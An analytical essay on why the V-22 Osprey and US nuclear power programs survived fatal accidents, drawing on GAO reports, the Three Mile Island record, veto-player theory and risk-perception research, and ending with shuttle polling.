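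For the next fiscal year, the Pentagon requested nothing for the V-22 and sought research money for a replacement helicopter, according to GAO's *The Navy's V-22 Osprey*. Congress provided $165 million toward buying V-22s for testing and $238 million for research, and barred the Pentagon from spending the research money on a helicopter. The Pentagon then withheld the $165 million. Its comptroller, Sean O'Keefe, told the House in April 1991 that Cheney "has no intention of proceeding with production". GAO ruled against the Pentagon again the following month.

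By June 1992 the Pentagon was withholding $790 million for the V-22, according to GAO's *Impoundment Control* (1992). The law required it to release the money unless Congress agreed within 45 days of session to cancel the funding. Congress did not, and the Pentagon released the money on 3 August (GAO 1992).

Two weeks before that deadline, on 20 July, a V-22 prototype crashed while landing at Quantico, Virginia, killing everyone aboard. Faulty parts and design problems had caused a fire in an engine housing. It was the second prototype to crash in 13 months. Incorrect wiring had caused the earlier crash, which killed no one.

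The timing strongly favored the program's opponents, but the money still arrived on schedule. In October 1992 the Navy gave Bell and Boeing, the companies that made the V-22, a $550 million contract for four new aircraft and changes to two prototypes. Vice President Dan Quayle announced the contract late in a presidential campaign in which Bill Clinton and Al Gore supported the V-22. Test flights resumed in August 1993.

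*The V-22 Controversy*, by Lieutenant Colonel Phil Tracy (1992), describes how Congress won. Bell and Boeing had subcontractors in 47 states and enlisted prominent former Marines to lobby for the aircraft. Curt Weldon, a Pennsylvania Republican, assembled a group of representatives that ranged from the conservative Bob Dornan to Ron Dellums, who had opposed the B-2 and complained that its supporters were selling it geographically. The Marine commandant, General Alfred Gray, told hearings that the V-22 was the only acceptable replacement for the CH-46.

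Tracy was a Marine officer who interviewed a Boeing lobbyist and staff who worked for the aircraft's supporters, so his account favors their side. But he also observed that by refusing to spend the money, Cheney turned an argument about an aircraft into one about Congress's control of federal spending. This helps explain the supporters' victory, because it gave members with no V-22 work in their districts a reason to oppose Cheney too.

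### The crashes of 2000

By 2000 the Marines were testing early production aircraft under realistic conditions. On 8 April, during a nighttime practice evacuation, an Osprey crashed near Tucson, Arizona, killing all 19 Marines aboard. The pilot was descending at more than 1,000 feet per minute, above the recommended limit of 800. An aircraft that descends too quickly under its rotors can sink into the air they push down and lose lift, a condition called vortex ring state.

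Marine investigators blamed "human factors" and pointed out that helicopters can have the same problem. Critics replied that tilting rotors were more susceptible to it. Because the Osprey's two rotors sit at opposite ends of its wing, losing lift on one side can also roll the aircraft over. Representative Walter Jones of North Carolina campaigned for at least ten years to clear the two pilots' names, according to POGO's *Osprey Odyssey*.

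The Marines resumed testing in June with slightly stricter flight limits. On 15 November they announced that the Osprey had proved effective and suitable for operations on land and at sea. Two days later the Pentagon's director of testing called the aircraft effective but not "operationally suitable", mainly because it was unreliable and hard to maintain, and recommended more research into vortex ring state. The Pentagon was due to decide in December on full production.

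On 11 December another Osprey crashed in North Carolina, killing all four Marines aboard. A hydraulic line had burst, and when the pilots tried to compensate, faulty software made the aircraft speed up and slow down violently. The pilot had more experience with the Osprey than anyone else in the program. The Marine Corps grounded the fleet.

Later that month, someone claiming to be an Osprey mechanic sent the press a letter and a secret recording. The letter accused a squadron commander of having his staff falsify maintenance records for two years, and the recording appeared to show him telling them to lie until the production decision. The commander admitted falsifying records, and the Marine Corps removed him. By September 2001 the military had found three Marines guilty of misconduct and reprimanded two. The director of testing had questioned whether the Osprey was reliable enough to use,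 and some of the people keeping its maintenance records had been trying to hide how reliable it was.

### Buying aircraft while they were grounded

William Cohen, the outgoing defense secretary, had appointed a four-member panel to review the program. Its leader, John Dailey, was a retired Marine general, which was not ideal for an independent review of a Marine aircraft. Another member, Eugene Covert of MIT, had served on the Rogers Commission. In April 2001 the panel reported that the Osprey had many problems with safety, training and reliability and was not ready for use, but that the basic tiltrotor technology was sound. It recommended continuing the program, with production cut to the "bare minimum" while engineers fixed the aircraft.

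The minimum production rate was about 11 or 12 aircraft a year. The Pentagon's comptroller and the Marine commandant both said that buying 12 would keep the subcontractors in business. So the government kept ordering Ospreys even though it had grounded them and planned to redesign them. It planned to store 19 finished aircraft and modify them later.

This is probably the clearest sign of the contractors' importance in this history, but it doesn't show that anyone was buying votes. An official who cared only about the Marines might have made the same choice, because suppliers that close a production line may not reopen it, and restarting production would have been slow and expensive if the redesigned Osprey worked.

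Edward Aldridge, the Pentagon's head of purchasing, took the decision on full production away from the Navy. In December 2001 he authorized new test flights but said he still needed proof that the Osprey was better than any alternative, could be safe and reliable, and was worth its cost. Cheney was vice president by the time flights resumed on 29 May 2002, 17 months after the second crash, with rerouted hydraulic lines and a better warning system.

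The Navy also relaxed the aircraft's requirements. The Osprey no longer had to be able to land like a helicopter without engine power, protect its crew from chemical and biological weapons, or let troops leave by rope. Critics called this "dumbing down". The program kept its missions, but the Marines would get a less capable aircraft than the one Congress had fought for.

After a year of flights, the Pentagon's new director of testing was satisfied with the hydraulic repairs and with what engineers had learned about vortex ring state. The Osprey became operational in 2007 and went to Iraq that year.

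### The record in service

Four fatal crashes revived the old doubts about the Osprey. They happened in Norway in March 2022, in California that June, in Australia in August 2023, and off Japan that November. The last killed all eight airmen aboard, and the military then grounded every Osprey for more than three months.

In February 2026, Diana Moldafsky presented the Government Accountability Office's findings to Congress in *Osprey Aircraft* (2026). She compared rates of serious accidents, meaning those that killed or badly injured someone, destroyed an aircraft or did at least $600,000 of damage. The Marines had about 8.6 such accidents per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal years 2015 through 2022, and about 13.9 in 2023 and 2024. The Air Force's rate rose from about 50.6 to 88.7.

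The Air Force has only about 50 Ospreys, so a few accidents can change its rate a lot, and rates also rise when a grounding reduces flying hours. But the longer record is poor too. The Air Force's Osprey had the highest serious accident rate of 37 Air Force aircraft types in five of the nine years GAO examined. The Marine version was among the ten worst of 21 Navy and Marine aircraft types in nine of ten years.

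GAO found that the office managing the Osprey had identified 79 risks involving the aircraft's parts and systems since 2010 and had closed 45 of them by June 2025. Six of the other 34 were dangers common to military flying, such as bird strikes. The remaining 28 had been open for a median of about nine years. GAO also found that the Osprey had more unresolved "catastrophic" risks than all but one other Navy or Marine aircraft.

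Officials blamed shifting budgets, hard engineering problems and the difficulty of taking aircraft out of service for repairs. They had documented the risks, so this differs a little from the gradual acceptance of a fault that Vaughan described at NASA, but crews flew with the danger in both cases. Investigators of the crash off Japan found that the program office had not shared what it learned from earlier studies of the gearboxes that drive the rotors. Between 2020 and 2025 the three services that fly the Osprey held no joint meeting to share what they knew about operating it.

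The Navy's aviation command began its own review in September 2023 and published it in December 2025 with 34 recommendations. Moldafsky said these could address several of GAO's concerns if the Pentagon carried them out. Some repairs may not be finished until the early or mid-2030s, according to Soha's *Thủy quân lục chiến Mỹ nhận chiếc MV-22B Osprey cuối cùng*, a Vietnamese news report.

The Marines received their 359th and last Osprey on 28 July 2026, according to Seapower's *U.S. Marine Corps receives final MV-22B Osprey, completing program of record* (2026), and they intend to fly the aircraft through 2055. In 1997 the Pentagon had planned to buy them 360, so they received all but one of the planned aircraft despite two fatal crashes in testing, a fraud and more crashes in service.

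### How many people have died?

Published death tolls differ mostly because they start in different years. *US Marine Corps welcomes delivery of final MV-22B Osprey* (Sampson, 2026) puts the toll at more than 60 service members since 2000. Soha gives a similar number but counts from the start of development, including test flights in the 1990s. *The V-22 Osprey Has Killed 62 People in Crashes*, by Ryan Caldwell, counts from the first flight in 1989.

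| Period | Accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Test crash at Quantico | 7 |
| 2000 | Arizona and North Carolina | 23 |
| 2010–2017 | Five accidents in service | 12 |
| 2022–2023 | Norway, California, Australia and Japan | 20 |
| Total | | 62 |

The figure for 2000 matches what the Marine commandant, General James Jones (2001), told the Senate, and Soha also gives at least 20 deaths in the four recent accidents. The tolls for 1992 and for 2010–2017 are commonly reported but less well sourced. The total agrees with Caldwell's, but only 55 of those deaths occurred since 2000, so Sampson's figure for deaths "since 2000" probably covers the aircraft's whole history. A few of the dead were civilians.

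### Did the contracts save it?

A map of subcontractors in 47 states doesn't prove political engineering, because it doesn't show how much work each state received. A handful of jobs gives a representative little reason to fight for a program. Defense money is concentrated, with ten states receiving 75 percent of defense contracts and spending since the Second World War, according to the publisher's description of Rundquist and Carsey's *Congress and Defense Spending*.

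Contracts can also follow industry without any political plan. In *The Arsenal of Democracy*, Rhode, Snyder and Strumpf (2017) found that a state's existing factories, especially aircraft factories, strongly predicted its share of military supply contracts in the Second World War, and that politics was at best a secondary influence. Officials who feared losing the war had good reason to ignore electoral maps, and they might feel freer to consider them in peacetime. Still, the V-22's main factories were near Philadelphia and Fort Worth, where Boeing and Bell already built helicopters.

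The political scientist Kenneth Mayer tested the idea more directly in *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991) and found that contracts only weakly affected how members of Congress voted. This is a serious problem for Spinney's account, which depends on legislators changing their behavior.

Rebecca Thorpe argues in *The American Warfare State* that earlier studies may have missed some of the effect of defense contracts because they generally assumed that a contract mattered equally wherever it went, whereas a district with few other industries depends on it much more. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain much of Cheney's defeat, because Philadelphia and Fort Worth have large and varied economies. The companies didn't announce their assembly plant in Amarillo, a much smaller city, until 1998.

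Studies of votes may also miss the influence of political engineering. Congress funded the V-22 through enormous defense bills, and a member who voted for one was also voting for hundreds of other things. A few determined people on the right committees could protect the aircraft without changing many votes. Weldon, who represented a district near Boeing's factory, fits this pattern fairly well.

Spreading contracts across many congressional districts did not protect the B-2 bomber from cuts after the collapse of the Soviet Union removed much of its purpose. The program had contracts in 383 districts, and the Air Force wanted 132 aircraft. Congress and the first Bush administration stopped at 20, and the Air Force later got one more by converting a test aircraft.

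Escalation of commitment is a weaker explanation. President Bush was the only official who clearly invoked sunk costs, and he did so to argue for stopping the spending. Aldridge's three conditions in 2001 all concerned the Osprey's future value. By 2004 Congress had provided $16.4 billion, about a third of the $48 billion the Pentagon then expected the program to cost, so most of the spending was still avoidable when the fleet was grounded in 2000. By contrast, NASA had committed nearly two-thirds of Apollo's final cost within months of the fire. Some Marine officers had spent most of their careers on the Osprey, and people rarely admit to continuing a project because of what they have already put into it. Escalation may therefore have had some influence, but there is little sign of it in the decisions that mattered.

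### Could helicopters have done the job?

Tracy thought the Marines' support was essential, and that without it Congress might have seen the V-22 as "pork" and let it be canceled. The Marines argued that they had no equivalent aircraft. An Osprey was supposed to carry 24 troops about 200 nautical miles at 250 knots, and it could carry three times the load of a CH-46 or fly five times as far.

Colonel Glenn Walters (2008), who had commanded the Osprey's test squadron, argued that a newer helicopter would still have to fly through enemy fire that an Osprey could fly over or around. Critics answered that Marines landing under fire would have to coordinate with slower aircraft anyway, and that an Osprey avoiding vortex ring state would have to descend slowly in full view of the enemy. GAO staff also doubted that the cabin would hold 24 Marines with their equipment.

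Whether the V-22 had a substitute depended on how people defined its job. Several helicopters could carry Marines from a ship to a nearby beach, as Cheney argued, and the Army told Congress that it had no need for the V-22. But the Marines required an aircraft that could make the trip quickly from far beyond the horizon, and no helicopter could. I find Cheney's argument reasonable for 1989, when the Marines still had time to buy something else.

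In 1990 Congress took that time away by prohibiting the Pentagon from spending the V-22's research money on a helicopter. By 2002 the CH-46s were more than a decade older, and officials were considering the S-92 and EH101 helicopters in case the Osprey failed its tests. The lack of a substitute, which the V-22's supporters had helped to create, later protected the program.

The Marines now depend on the Osprey far more than they did in 2000. It provides about three-quarters of their rotary-wing support. According to Sampson, Lieutenant General William Swan, who heads Marine aviation, said in July 2026 that commanders "build operations around the assumption that the MV-22B will be there". A long grounding would stop most of that work. This may be why the stand-down after the crash off Japan lasted a little over three months, while the one that began in 2000 lasted 17 months.

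## Who can stop a program: civilian and naval reactors after Three Mile Island

Dick Cheney could not stop the V-22 because Congress had final control over its funding. No single body had that kind of control over American civilian nuclear power. A company that wanted a new reactor needed investors, a cooperative state commission and a federal license, and it often had to win in court as well. The Navy ran reactors of the same basic kind but needed almost no consent from outside the federal government.

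After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities ordered no new reactors for nearly three decades, while the Navy kept launching nuclear-powered ships. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of the technology from the effect of who decides about it. The comparison is imperfect because the damaged reactor was civilian and the Navy has never reported a comparable accident.

### Two ways of running a reactor

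Civilian nuclear power grew out of the Navy's submarine program, according to Brookings' *Three Strikes and Out?* (2016). Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led that program, also oversaw the first full-scale civilian plant, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. The private market grew quickly after 1963, when a New Jersey utility ordered a commercial-scale plant from General Electric.

The Navy owns its reactors and is their only customer. One office, Naval Reactors, oversees their design, approves the people who run them, and sets and enforces the safety rules. The office is part of both the Navy and the Energy Department. Naval reactors don't need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian plants. Congress can refuse to fund a naval reactor, but banks and counties have no say.

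A private company had to satisfy many more people, and each had a different way of refusing.

| Who could block a civilian reactor | How | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Stop lending | The main owner of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire went bankrupt in 1988 |
| State utility commissions | Refuse to let the company charge customers for the plant | Pennsylvania's commission did this to Three Mile Island after the accident |
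| The NRC | Withhold a license | It issued no new operating licenses for almost a year after the accident |
| State legislatures | Ban new plants | California did so in 1976, until the federal government could dispose of the waste |
| Courts | Suspend a decision during an appeal | An appeal held up the restart of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor in 1985 |
| Local governments | Refuse to help plan an evacuation | Suffolk County, New York, did this to the Shoreham plant |

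Political scientists call someone whose consent is necessary for a change a *veto player*. Having many of them makes existing arrangements hard to change. A licensed reactor keeps running unless someone shuts it down, but a new one can't be built without every veto player's agreement. So an accident that made each veto player a little more reluctant would do far more to prevent new reactors than to close existing ones.

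### The accident

According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators of Unit 2, one of the plant's two reactors, stopped at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, and the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in its cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. Control room instruments indicated that it had closed, so the operators did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam.

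The operators also could not see how much water was left around the fuel, because the reactor vessel had no water gauge. They relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system, and that level looked high. Fearing that the tank would fill completely, they cut back the emergency cooling water. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The water dropped below the top of the fuel, and about half the core melted.

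Very little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray. The highest possible dose at the edge of the site was below 100 millirem, about what people there receive from natural sources in a year. Later studies found negligible health effects. But for several days nobody could be sure the danger was small, and after the governor advised pregnant women and small children near the plant to leave, well over 100,000 people did.

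### The Kemeny Commission and the new rules

President Jimmy Carter, who had served in Rickover's program as a young officer, appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 the commission reported that the operators' mistakes had turned a minor failure into a serious accident, but it blamed those mistakes on poor training, confusing instructions, the company and the NRC. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. They recovered in time, and nobody made sure operators at other plants learned from it.

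The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island wanted stricter government standards, but it warned that "merely meeting the requirements of a government regulation does not guarantee safety". It told the industry to set and police its own standards.

Kemeny's commission recommended changes to nuclear power but, unlike the Rogers Commission seven years later, did not urge the country to support the program it had investigated. It said that its findings neither showed that nuclear power was too dangerous to continue nor justified expanding it aggressively. Several members wanted a moratorium on new plants, but no version won a majority.

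The NRC resumed licensing with a low-power license in February 1980 and a full-power one that August. It required better valves, piping and backup water supplies, improved control rooms, and more operator training. It also stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and required companies to have emergency plans and rehearse them with state and local officials.

The civilian nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. It sends experienced staff from other companies to inspect plants and grades the results privately. Companies had reason to cooperate because another accident anywhere would hurt all of them. The institute's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of Nautilus, the Navy's first nuclear submarine.

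The industry survived, judged by the number of operating plants. Over the rest of the 1980s, the NRC licensed more than 40 reactors to run at full power, all of which companies had started building before the accident, and nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from about 11 percent to almost 20 percent.

### Orders collapsed before the accident

Utilities had mostly stopped ordering reactors by 1975. The counts below are federal energy statistics as commonly reported, and other tallies differ by a few reactors.

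| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1974 | About 108 | About 16 |
| 1975–1978 | About 13 | About 37 |
| 1979–1984 | 0 | About 60 |

Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, found that utilities placed their last reactor order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. About 40 percent of all cancellations came before 1979.

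They attribute much of the decline to slower growth in demand for electricity. Demand grew by roughly 7 percent a year from about 1960 until the early 1970s, a rate that doubles it in about ten years. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, growth fell to around 3 percent, which adds only a third in the same time. Utilities had ordered plants for the faster growth. They normally keep 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35 percent more, and the margin stayed between 30 and 41 percent through 1984.

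High interest rates made the problem worse. A utility borrows for years before a reactor earns anything, and at 10 percent interest an unpaid debt nearly doubles in seven years. Rates peaked at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981. Costs had also been rising before the accident, partly because companies rushed to build bigger reactors before learning from smaller ones. Some began construction with as little as 10 percent of the design finished. A 1978 law opened the market to independent power producers, and investors in new plants could no longer assume that a utility's customers would pay for overruns.

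Koomey and Hultman say that nobody will probably ever know exactly how much each cause contributed. But they conclude that the other causes together mattered more for new orders than the accident did. They also point out that France, Germany and Britain had rising costs and delays without an accident like Three Mile Island.

Others give the accident a larger role. A Just Security opinion article on AI policy (2025) cites a statistical analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide, and it reports that nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed expanding nuclear power by 1984. The pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute's *The Double Symbolism of the Three Mile Island Restart* blames a wave of new NRC rules for soaring costs and the end of new construction. The rules did raise costs, but a before-and-after comparison centered on 1979 also includes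 the effects of slumping demand and high interest rates. Rules written after the accident can't explain why orders fell from about 28 in 1974 to four in 1975.

### What the accident added

The new rules may have hurt companies with half-built reactors most. Reactors started in 1973 and 1974 took longest to build, and Koomey and Hultman suggest that these were just far enough along in 1979 to be expensive to alter. They offer this only as a possibility, because overcapacity also gave utilities a reason to build slowly.

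The accident also damaged the industry's credibility, because its leaders had told the public that such an accident could not happen. Opponents were well placed to use this loss of credibility. Activists fighting the Diablo Canyon plant in California and the Seabrook plant had already taught themselves reactor engineering and regulatory law, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*.

Under the emergency-planning rule, a plant needed a workable evacuation plan before it could run at full power. A local government could therefore obstruct a plant by refusing to take part in the planning, which the NRC probably did not intend. Suffolk County decided in 1983 that nobody could safely evacuate the area around Shoreham, on Long Island. The company finished the reactor at a cost of more than $5 billion, then agreed in 1989 to close it without selling its power commercially. Massachusetts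 tried the same tactic against Seabrook, just across its border, but the NRC changed its rules to accept a plan written by the company and licensed the plant in 1990.

Unit 1, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, shows how several weak vetoes, one after another, can keep a reactor shut for years. The company had shut it down to refuel before the accident, and the NRC ordered it to stay shut until hearings settled whether the company could run it safely. Some operators then cheated on their licensing exams, which reopened the question. Engineers found corroded tubes in the steam generators. In 1982 voters in three nearby counties opposed a restart by about two to one in a nonbinding referendum. A citizens' group argued that the NRC had to consider the psychological harm of restarting, and won in an appeals court before losing in the Supreme Court in 1983.

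The NRC voted in May 1985 to allow the restart, but another appeal delayed it until October. None of these opponents could close Unit 1 permanently, but together they kept it shut for six and a half years. Meanwhile, Pennsylvania's utility commission barred the plant's owner, General Public Utilities, from charging customers for either reactor, and the company nearly went bankrupt.

### Why the Navy carried on

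On 24 May 1979, eight weeks after the accident, Rickover explained his program to a House subcommittee. He rejected the idea that it had a single trick others could copy. His office followed each reactor from design to disposal, and he chose the officers himself. They were trained and examined continually, and captains reported problems directly to him. He also suggested that the utilities create a central technical organization, since few of them had enough expertise of their own. The industry founded its institute within months.

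Rickover had a good record to defend. The Navy had operated nuclear ships since 1955 without a reactor accident or a release of radiation that it considered harmful, and it still makes that claim after more than 7,000 combined years of reactor operation. The loss of Thresher is consistent with that claim, although its reactor shut down as the submarine sank. SUBSAFE left reactors to Rickover's office.

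The public also had little contact with naval reactors. They are smaller than those in power stations, spend much of their time at sea and usually run at low power in port. Nobody pays for them through an electricity bill. People living near a naval base can protest, but they have no licensing hearing where they can demand documents. Foreign governments have more power. New Zealand banned nuclear-powered ships from its ports by law in 1987, but the Navy sent them elsewhere.

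The weakness of this arrangement is that the office that wants the reactors also judges whether they are safe. Congress tried to end that conflict on the civilian side in 1974 by splitting the Atomic Energy Commission. Naval Reactors asks the NRC to review new designs but doesn't have to take its advice. A less demanding successor to Rickover could have let standards slip for years without many outsiders noticing, as they did in the shuttle program.

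It is hard to tell whether the Navy's program continued because of its good record or because it was free from vetoes, since it never had to recover from a melted core. France is a useful comparison because it used the American type of reactor for civilian power. Its state-owned utility built nearly all of the country's reactors under a national plan, and local opponents had few ways to stop it. France went on starting new reactors after Three Mile Island, and nuclear power supplied about three-quarters of its electricity by 1990. French planners had also decided after the 1973 oil shock that they had no good substitute for nuclear power, whereas American utilities could burn coal. Construction eventually slowed because France, too, had built more than it needed.

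But central control does not guarantee that a program will survive. The U.S. Army also ran reactors inside the government, and it abandoned them in the years after an accident at its SL-1 reactor killed three men in 1961.

### Limiting the bill

The federal government did protect the civilian nuclear industry from ruinous accident claims. In the 1950s manufacturers and utilities feared that a single large accident would bankrupt them, and private insurers would not cover the whole risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the total the industry would have to pay the public for an accident at $560 million. Insurers covered the first $60 million and the government the remaining $500 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with charges that all reactor owners would pay after an accident.

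The Price-Anderson Act's liability cap was in force when utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and when they ordered none in 1979, so the rise and fall of orders had other causes. The act probably made the first plants possible, but it did not cover the losses that worried investors after Three Mile Island, such as a wrecked plant, electricity bought to replace its output, or a reactor that cost five times its original estimate. Insurers paid about $70 million in claims and legal costs from the accident, well below the cap. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion, and General Public Utilities had only $300 million of insurance on its own property.

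Congress has kept renewing the protection, most recently in 2024 for another 40 years, and the industry's combined coverage now exceeds $16 billion. Little construction followed until recently. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, opened Watts Bar 2 in 2016, 43 years after work on it began, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, years late and at more than twice their expected cost.

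### Bringing back Unit 1

Unit 1 ran until 20 September 2019, although its license lasted until 2034. Physics Today's *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close?* lists cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand among the reasons American reactors were closing. Exelon, which then owned Unit 1, said the reactor was losing money and that Pennsylvania's lawmakers had refused to subsidize it, according to Business Standard's *US to revive 3 shuttered nuclear plants to meet rising electricity demand*.

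Then data centers raised the demand for electricity again. In 2024 Constellation Energy, the new owner, announced that it would spend $1.6 billion to restart Unit 1, and it renamed the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center. Microsoft agreed to buy the power for 20 years at a high price, giving the plant the kind of customer that the builders of the 1970s had lost.

The federal government has helped with financing and faster licensing. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, as part of a plan to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. The Energy Department is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart three closed plants, including $1 billion for Unit 1. In October 2026 it also conditionally offered Constellation up to $5 billion to increase the output of existing reactors, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE offers Constellation up to $5B for nuclear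 uprates*.

The NRC has been shortening the process for everyone else. It approved construction of four small reactors at a Texas site within the 18-month schedule, though they still need an operating license, according to Kovaleski's *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor*. *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, by the investment writer Gayed (2026), reports that contested license hearings should now spend about four months on evidence instead of nine or more. A proposed rule, open for comment until 17 December 2026, would end mandatory reviews by the NRC's independent safety advisers for 85 license renewals, according to Gayed's *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (2026). These changes make civilian reactors a little more like naval ones because fewer outsiders can delay them, but they also remove some of the people most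 likely to notice a mistake.

Even with this support, Unit 1 has needed several permissions. The grid regulator had to approve the transfer of 760 megawatts of connection rights from a Philadelphia plant, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). Residents still voiced concerns about the restart at a public meeting in July, according to The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027* (2026). The environmental review ended in September with a finding of no significant impact, and Constellation has asked the NRC for an exemption and three license amendments that would let the reactor operate until 2034, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

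Critics object to the restarts for different reasons. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Business Standard that the companies and the government were not spending enough on safety. Jack Spencer of the conservative Heritage Foundation opposed the loans, arguing that projects in such demand should not need public money. The Palisades plant in Michigan, which is further along, began loading fuel in August 2026 and then paused when a fuel assembly tilted.

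Unit 1 was still shut in early December 2026, and the NRC had not announced approval of its restart. Constellation needs that approval before it can load fuel, according to Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers*. Constellation expects to deliver 835 megawatts in 2027. Unit 2 will stay closed, and a separate company is finishing the cleanup.

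## Who died: volunteers, professionals and bystanders

Another reason some programs recover from fatal accidents more easily than others may be that societies forgive deaths among people who chose the danger. The sailors who run the Navy's reactors chose a dangerous career, while most people who live near a civilian power station had little say over the reactor.

Astronauts have argued this themselves. Virgil Grissom, who died in the Apollo 1 fire, had said that if astronauts died he wanted people to accept it, and that "the conquest of space is worth the risk of life". As an explanation of why programs survive, the argument has four premises:

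1. The people who died knew that the work was dangerous.
2. They were free to refuse it.
3. The public objects less to their deaths than to the deaths of people who had no choice.
4. Leaders therefore face less pressure to end the program.

Grissom's death casts doubt on the first premise. He had accepted the risks of spaceflight, but he died on the ground, in a test that nobody had classed as dangerous. The last two premises need separate evidence, because an astronaut's consent might excuse NASA morally without changing any votes in Congress.

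### Starr's thousandfold difference

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to quantify the difference between risks that people choose and risks that they can't avoid. His article in *Science* inferred what people will tolerate from what they have tolerated in the past, a method called revealed preferences. Starr assumed that national accident records show consistent patterns that last long enough to help with predictions (Otway and Cohen, *Revealed Preferences*, 1975).

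For each activity he estimated the death rate per hour of exposure and the yearly benefit per person in dollars. His voluntary group included hunting and skiing, and his involuntary group consisted of cars, airliners, electric power and natural disasters. He plotted risk against benefit and concluded from the gap between the two groups that the public would accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. He also concluded that acceptable risk rises with about the third power of the benefit, so an activity that is twice as useful can be about eight times as dangerous.

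The factor of 1,000 depends on that cubic relationship. If risk *R* and benefit *B* follow *R* = *kB*³ in both groups, with a different *k* for each, the ratio between the two groups' risks is the same at every level of benefit. But when Otway and Cohen fitted curves to Starr's own data, risk rose with about the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. With those curves, the ratio changes with the level of benefit and is 1 where they cross.

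Otway and Cohen didn't trust their own curves much either, because there were so few data points. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural disasters, so the position of that point was arbitrary, which left only three involuntary activities. Calling air travel involuntary is also debatable. For electricity, Starr estimated a benefit of about $1,000 per person a year, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave about $100. On a cubic curve, a tenfold change in benefit corresponds to a thousandfold change in risk, which is as large as the difference Starr reported.

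Otway and Cohen also objected that accident records show how dangerous an activity was, while people decide according to how dangerous they think it is. People also take risks for reasons such as prestige, which is an important motive in national programs. They still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk are important to whether people accept it. So Starr was probably right that people tolerate more risk when they choose it, but the figure of 1,000 is unreliable.

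Even a reliable figure would not show that the public forgives a program for deaths, because Starr measured the risks people take for their own benefit. A skier's willingness to risk a broken neck is weak evidence of how other people will judge the resort if he dies there.

### Dread and signal value

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues took a more direct approach by asking people to rate 30 activities and technologies for risk, benefit and several other qualities. The participants were mostly members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses. For the same benefit, they would tolerate more risk from a voluntary activity, as Starr had claimed, but also from one that was familiar, controllable or had well-known dangers. These qualities tend to occur together, so some of the effect attributed to voluntariness may come from the others.

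*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes research meant to help officials anticipate how the public will respond to hazards. Slovic grouped the qualities that worry people into dread and unfamiliarity. People dread hazards that seem uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfair in who bears the risk. Unfamiliar hazards are new, invisible or slow to do harm. Nuclear reactors score high on both dread and unfamiliarity.

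From this Slovic developed the idea of an accident's *signal value*, meaning how strongly people take it as a warning of worse to come. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the families and friends of the dead, because people understand trains. A small reactor accident can alarm a whole country if people think it shows that engineers don't understand reactors. His main example, Three Mile Island, killed nobody, so whether victims had accepted the risk can't explain the public's reaction.

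Signal value explains the public's fear better than it explains the industry's decline, since utilities had mostly stopped ordering reactors by 1975. The explanation can also become circular if people judge an accident's signal value only after seeing how much trouble it caused. But researchers can measure dread and unfamiliarity before an accident, so the idea is easier to test than a general appeal to public mood.

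The risk revealed by a shuttle accident falls mainly on future crews. Most Americans who watched Challenger break apart would never be in danger from the shuttle, so they could grieve for the crew and still support the next launch.

### What Americans told pollsters

Most Americans supported the next launch. The table uses figures from Gallup's *Americans Want Space Shuttle Program to Go On* (2003), a second report from the following week (Gallup 2003) and one from the summer the shuttle returned to flight (Gallup 2005). CBS News conducted the last poll, and Gallup conducted the others.

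| Date | Question | For human flights | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–30 Jan 1986 | Concentrate on unmanned missions, or maintain a manned program "as well"? | 67% | 21% |
| 7–10 Mar 1986 | "In light of" the disaster, should the US continue the manned shuttle program? | 80% | 17% |
| 2 Feb 2003 | The same question, about the disaster "yesterday" | 82% | 15% |
| 2 Feb 2003 | Unmanned missions, or manned "as well"? | 73% | 22% |
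| 7–9 Feb 2003 | Concentrate on unmanned missions, or on a manned program? | 52% | 37% |
| 24–26 Jun 2005 | Should the US continue the manned shuttle program? | 74% | 21% |
| 29 Jul–2 Aug 2005 | Continue it, "given the costs and risks involved in space exploration"? | 59% | n/a |

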